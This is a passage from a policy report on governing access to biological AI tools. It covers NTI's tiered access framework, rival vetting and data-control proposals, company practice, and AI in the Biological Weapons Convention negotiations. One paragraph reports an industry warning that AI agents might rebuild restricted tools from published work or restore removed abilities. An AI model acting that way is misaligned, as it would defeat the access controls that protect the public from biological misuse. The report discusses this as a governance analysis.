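Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the global South. Access for poorer countries is also in dispute at the treaty talks in Geneva. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not software, to make the decisions. Carter and Butchello's main reply is that an open model isn't necessarily accessible, because someone without powerful computers or programming skills can do little with a free download. An API supplies the computing power and is easier to use. This is a good answer for researchers who want to run a tool, but a weaker one for those who want to examine how it works and build on it. Some APIs do let users retrain a model on their own data. The checks for full access also rely on publications and grants, which researchers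 at new institutions are less likely to have.

A shared platform might not solve the trust problem. Interviewees warned that foreign scientists might be unable to use a platform run by the American government. One interviewee said that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

Cost is another objection. The smaller organisations in the case studies had to pay for cloud computing and for lawyers to write licences, and someone had to check each user. Many interviewees thought the simple registration at level 2 would be little trouble for users, but a university group with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even that. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free computing, and shared platforms to take over the checks. That would help small laboratories, but interviewees expected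 the platforms to be expensive, and somebody would still have to pay for them.

Open science remains an obstacle to managing access, as it was in the 2023 report, because most journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. One American national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, for use only by federal agencies, and found that very few journals would publish results from it. Carter and Butchello would treat peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access wherever possible, and a platform could give reviewers the full model.

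The risk levels depend on judgement. A proper assessment requires knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, which most developers don't have, and the organisations in the case studies had often made their decisions ad hoc. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point for developers without expert help. Two developers could still put similar tools at different levels, and a developer eager to publish has a reason to choose the lower one. The framework has no outside body to correct them. RAND plans a calculator that would help developers assess their own tools, but it will not certify that a tool is safe.

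AI agents, general-purpose models that can carry out long tasks with other software, are a newer difficulty because they may weaken any control that depends on restricting individual tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. They might also restore abilities that the developer had removed. The Forum still supports giving trusted users access first. If its warning proves right, managed access will still slow some people down, but for less time.

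### Other proposals for who should check, and what

In early 2026, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposed moving most of the vetting from a tool's host to researchers' institutions. The proposal borrows from the rules that make banks verify their customers to prevent money laundering. A researcher would apply through a university, company or other institution, which would confirm the researcher's identity and vouch for the planned use. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused tools could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of excluded users so that someone banned by one could not move to another.

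The host would also screen the model's outputs and look for suspicious patterns over time. If a model produced sequences resembling an influenza virus, a reviewer would let a vaccine developer's work continue but look more closely if the user had said she was studying mitochondrial genomes. NTI's framework does not require the host of a level 3 API to ask users what they intend to do, so the host would find such a mismatch harder to notice.

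Vouching would spare small laboratories much of the work of checking strangers, but it makes bias worse, because independent researchers would have to find an institution willing to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues accept that a government could set up a front institution and that a patient insider might escape notice. Their scheme also cannot control access to tools that people can download and run themselves.

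Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling data instead of finished tools. They divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of data falls in BDL-0, which has no restrictions. BDL-4 covers data that could teach a model what makes a likely pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. At the upper levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they would run their code on a secure computer and take out only results that had passed a check. The rules would apply to new data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

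The BDL scheme is much closer to a pandemic-only policy than NTI's framework is. All its restricted levels concern viruses, so data on toxins, and on bacteria such as anthrax, would fall into BDL-0. A company could freely publish new toxin data under this scheme, while NTI's framework might put a tool trained on that data at level 3 or 4.

Bloomfield and colleagues go further than NTI on the problem of judgement. They want Congress to have an independent board write objective rules that bind every scientist, including those without government funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Binding rules would give developers less room to do what is convenient for them, but they require legislation, while a developer could adopt NTI's levels immediately.

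The month after the framework appeared, Yassif, who co-wrote NTI's 2023 and 2024 reports, published an article supporting controls on data. She argued that they could still work because most of the data needed to train future models does not exist yet. She left open whether they should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range of biological data.

### What is already in use

Some companies had adopted tiered access before NTI published its own tiers. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. NTI proposes the same pattern for level 2, though companies also restrict access to protect their business.

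Microsoft and IBBIS have run a stricter system since October 2025 for access to material from the DNA screening study. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The materials are tiered by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. The rules also allow material to be declassified as risks subside, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

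The journal *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. The case shows that a top journal can publish research while access to its hazardous details is managed. The arrangement is a less useful model for small laboratories, because Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently.

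The closest thing to adoption of the NTI framework is a plan by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development. CEPI is building an AI system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to speed up the work from tracking a new pathogen to seeking vaccine approval. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe tiered access, with stricter verification for users of riskier data and tools. An automated agent could also monitor the system for misuse. The same tiers would protect clinical records, human genome data and companies' private designs, so CEPI would need many of these controls even without a biosecurity risk.

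This isn't independent evidence that the framework works. Carter, the framework's lead author, is also a biosecurity consultant to CEPI, and CEPI staff contributed to NTI's paper. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy, funded the paper and is CEPI's partner on the engine's biosecurity. Technical development has also only just begun. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants told CEPI that decisions about whom to trust should consider local circumstances and be made under representative and transparent governance. CEPI is still working out how to do that.

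Support for managed access has grown faster than use of NTI's four levels. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reported that RAND had listed protecting biological tools and datasets among nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. Carter and Olsen say that developers of many highly capable biological tools are adopting managed access, but they don't name any that use NTI's levels. Yassif wrote that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. Clearer tiers could settle where a toxin design tool belongs. NTI is looking to funders and governments to create incentives for wider adoption.

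## AI in the Biological Weapons Convention meetings

NTI can ask governments to adopt its ideas, but only governments can negotiate. They do so in Geneva, where the Working Group of the Biological Weapons Convention has been discussing ways to strengthen the treaty since 2023. AI has featured in speeches or side events at every session since August 2025, but it has had much less effect on the text that the diplomats are negotiating.

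### How the talks work

The treaty has no inspectorate, and its only staff are the four people in the Implementation Support Unit, a UN office that organises the meetings. In the 1990s states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001. The 2022 Review Conference created the Working Group to renew that effort and gave it seven topics: international cooperation, science and technology, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for states that suffer an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. It also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation.

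The group decides by consensus, so any of the 189 member states can block its report. If adopted, the report goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes how one objection can stop the process. During 2024, many states wanted a special conference the following year to set up both mechanisms. Near the end of the December session, Russia put forward its own interpretation of the group's mandate, and the plan failed.

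Delegates at the 2022 conference had hoped for a report by the end of 2025. The December 2025 session ended without one, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair announced an extra session for February 2026.

### How AI entered the meetings

In February 2024, experts from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste, Italy, to try out a scientific advisory body for the treaty. As a test topic, they discussed how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, first together and then in two breakout groups. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024), the participants informally endorsed a report but did not try to write recommendations. The exercise showed that experts from different regions could accept a common account of a discussion about AI, but it did not test whether they could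 agree on what governments should do, which is where a real advisory body would probably struggle.

NTI held a side event on AI alongside the Working Group meeting in August 2025. Helen Clark, who had signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement the month before, opened it with a video message calling for a "stronger, better-resourced" treaty.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. The visible follow-up has been modest. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event in Geneva on AI tools for implementing the treaty. The programme (UNODA, 2026) promised practical near-term uses and left more ambitious ones until models were "more mature" and better data was available. In the negotiations that week, American diplomats questioned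 the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events record no American proposal for an AI verification system in those negotiations.

UNIDIR (2026) describes a project in Hamburg that trains an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. A deviation could mean that someone has replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. The work is at an early stage, and the method would need data from inside factories, which the treaty gives nobody the right to collect. AI also makes older methods of verification less useful. A newly designed agent, for example, would not be on any list of dangerous pathogens. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that such lists and inspections of facilities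 are increasingly inadequate.

Diplomats have also had several briefings. UNIDIR's online session *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, held on 5 February 2026, four days before the Working Group met, covered how general-purpose AI is changing biological research. In August, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told delegates what their systems could and could not do. The organisers wrote in their announcement that frontier AI was beginning to lower the barrier of tacit knowledge. This is a stronger claim than the randomised study of novices supports, though that study tested older models.

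The Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer, used AI as one argument for finishing the report. In August 2026, he mentioned the AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between such capabilities and states' ability to understand how to govern them and prevent misuse. He told delegates that closing this gap was "precisely why our work here matters".

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar appeal by video when the group's final scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports his warning that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to use. He said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*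 (2026).

### What a scientific advisory body could do

The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair submitted that October, does not mention AI by name. It encourages states to voluntarily monitor "emerging and converging technologies", scan for future risks and share what they learn. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session mention no proposal to add AI by name. General wording won't go out of date as quickly, but it gives nobody a specific task concerning AI.

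The proposed science mechanism could take on such a task. Under the October 2025 draft, it would work in this order:

1. The Review Conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties can assign specific topics within them.
2. A Review Group, to which every member state can nominate one expert, meets for four days and writes a general review.
3. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts, serving as individuals, meets twice for three days and writes findings and recommendations.
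4. Both documents go to the next Meeting of States Parties.

The experts would adopt their texts by consensus but record minority views. UNIDIR reports that speakers with experience of other advisory bodies thought recording dissent openly was legitimate and often more useful than forcing agreement.

The mechanism could set up a temporary working group of up to 15 people for a question that needs specialists, such as how to assess a protein design tool. The group could include outside experts and invite people from industry to contribute. But it would need funding, and any member state could block it by objecting before a deadline.

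The mechanism would cover risks, benefits and developments in how countries govern science. It could therefore compare ways of managing access to biological AI tools, including NTI's four levels, but it could not impose any of them because the draft gives it no authority to make decisions.

In August 2026 states reached a compromise on scientific reports. The Review Group will report to states annually, and the Review Conference, which meets every five years, will receive a compilation. Some states had wanted the reports to go only to the Review Conference. Even with annual reports, a topic assigned one December would probably not produce a full report until the next. An open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared in half that time. Annual reporting would be too slow for warnings about a particular model, but it could help states decide which capabilities to worry about.

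The mechanism might not be permanent either. A United Nations transcript from August shows delegates discussing a clause requiring the Review Conference to decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate.

### Access to tools, and the older dispute over transfers

The October 2025 draft contains no proposal to limit who can use biological AI tools. The closest passages ask states to prevent the misuse of biology arising from new technologies and encourage them to update their laws on materials and technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses. A government could cite either to justify access controls, but neither would require them. When the August 2026 session opened, states had submitted only one working paper, in which Iran proposed a ban on attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

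At a side event, a speaker told delegates more about the tools and presented RAND's risk index. UNIDIR says the index is meant to flag dangerous capabilities early without "blanket restrictions on responsible research". Even voluntary rules for scientists are contentious in the negotiations. The draft welcomes the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code of conduct, but in August the United States wanted to delete the reference, while China would accept no wording weaker than "acknowledge".

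Any proposal to restrict the tools would run into a decades-old dispute. Under Article X of the treaty, states promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Some importing countries argue that sanctions, and refusals to license exports for peaceful use, violate Article X. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each state decides for itself what the article requires, because the treaty has no protocol or institution to settle the matter.

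Both sides can cite past Review Conferences. Several declared that states should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, and several also called for effective national export controls. The October draft repeats both points.

In an automatic United Nations transcript of the last meeting in August 2026, India, which was mediating, named the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany as negotiators on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. States agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said. They could not agree on whether a new advisory group on cooperation "may", "should" or "will" report on its subject. Cuba wanted the text to refer to "obstacles" to cooperation instead of "challenges".

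This dispute could extend to AI. Suppose an American law required the host of a protein design tool to check its users, and the host turned away a Cuban vaccine researcher. Cuba could call this a denial of technology for peaceful use, and the United States could call it a legitimate precaution. If the host refused her under its own policy, the United States could reply that the decision was private. Some of NTI's interviewees had already raised a similar worry about a platform run by the American government.

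The proposed cooperation mechanism could ease this conflict. It would aim in part to help states take "full benefit" of scientific advances, so a country might request money to give its scientists supervised access to tools hosted elsewhere, which would fit NTI's case for API access. However, the money is uncertain because contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and in August 2026 the United States objected to text that would let donors other than member states contribute.

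Many states want a mechanism for cooperation as much as others want one for scientific advice, so negotiators have kept the texts on the two closely matched. As a result, a dispute about export licences can delay the scientific advisory body, which would study AI.

### Speeches about catastrophe and a treaty about every weapon

Guterres told the December session that biological weapons could cause "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers". That description fits a pandemic much better than a ricin poisoning or a crop disease. Neither the treaty nor the measures in the October draft are limited to weapons that could do that much harm. The draft's list of possible partners for responding to an attack includes the World Organisation for Animal Health and the International Plant Protection Convention.

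Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for UNIDIR, that measures to strengthen the treaty must keep this breadth and cover all biological threats, which now include AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel (equipment and supplies). A microbe that spoils fuel, for example, could disable vehicles without infecting anyone.

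Two papers published by NTI disagree about whether the Biological Weapons Convention's definition of a biological weapon is broad enough. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that the treaty implicitly focuses on diseases of people, animals and plants, and proposes expanding it to cover damage to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that a definition based on purpose already adapts to new technology. It identifies the treaty's main weakness as the difficulty of proving hostile intent, and the resulting lack of verification.

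The case for leaving the definition unchanged is stronger for the fuel-spoiling microbe than for a cyberattack on a laboratory. Article I does not specify what a biological agent must harm, so it may already cover the microbe. A cyberattack may involve no biological agent, and covering it would require new commitments from states that have struggled to agree on much smaller changes.

The choice of experts may influence which threats receive attention. At the August session, Panama's delegate wanted the text to guarantee regional representation on the science body because vulnerabilities differ between Latin America, Africa and Europe. Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if people discussed the outbreaks that affect his country without representatives from its region. A committee with many experts from farming countries might give crop and livestock diseases more weight than they get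 in the speeches.

### Almost complete, but not agreed

By the end of the August 2026 session, states had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. The report is less secure than this figure suggests, because states have accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they will accept the whole. If the report fails, nothing obliges them to stand by any of it. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm text they had already accepted informally.

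The unresolved issues included sanctions, donors to the cooperation fund, regional and gender balance among the experts, and whether verification measures could be legally binding. States also disagreed about the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties and whether the new bodies should work by consensus. Russia would not accept one paragraph on the science mechanism separately from the question of consensus. Guthrie writes that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft's direction, and names Russia and Iran as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. Russia and Iran were not the only obstacle, since the United States also objected to particular passages.

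States had not adopted the report when the December session opened, and the session runs until 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". He said states would then be back where they were in 2021, before they had even agreed to hold these talks.

### Is the process too slow for AI?

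In August the chair told delegates that the 2027 Review Conference might need to put some decisions into effect immediately, because states could otherwise be waiting until the next one, in 2032. Verification will take longer, since the October draft proposes only another working group, which would report to the 2032 conference. During the four years of the current talks, AI models went from designing individual proteins to writing complete genomes for working viruses. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the treaty's future depends on ambitious prevention efforts that keep pace with biology.

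Defenders of the process can argue that only the treaty binds states. Its obligations, including the Article IV duty to prevent the making of biological weapons, apply to the United States, China, Russia and Iran, while the AIxBio Global Forum's advice is not binding.

This is a good argument for the treaty but a weaker one for waiting on the talks, because the treaty's obligations already apply and a government that wants access controls on dangerous tools can legislate now. The science mechanism would provide advice but impose no new obligations. It would help by giving rival governments a shared account of what the tools can do, which might make compatible national rules easier to write.

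The 2027 conference could also take the quicker step of declaring that the duty to prevent weapons-making extends to the misuse of biological AI tools, similar to the 2006 declaration on artificially created agents. This would need consensus, but no new institution or budget.

If the talks fail, some delegates have privately suggested using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Guthrie notes that the protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states could arrange scientific advice without balancing it against a cooperation mechanism. But the protocol concerns the use of weapons, so it is a poor basis for controlling tools that might help someone develop them.
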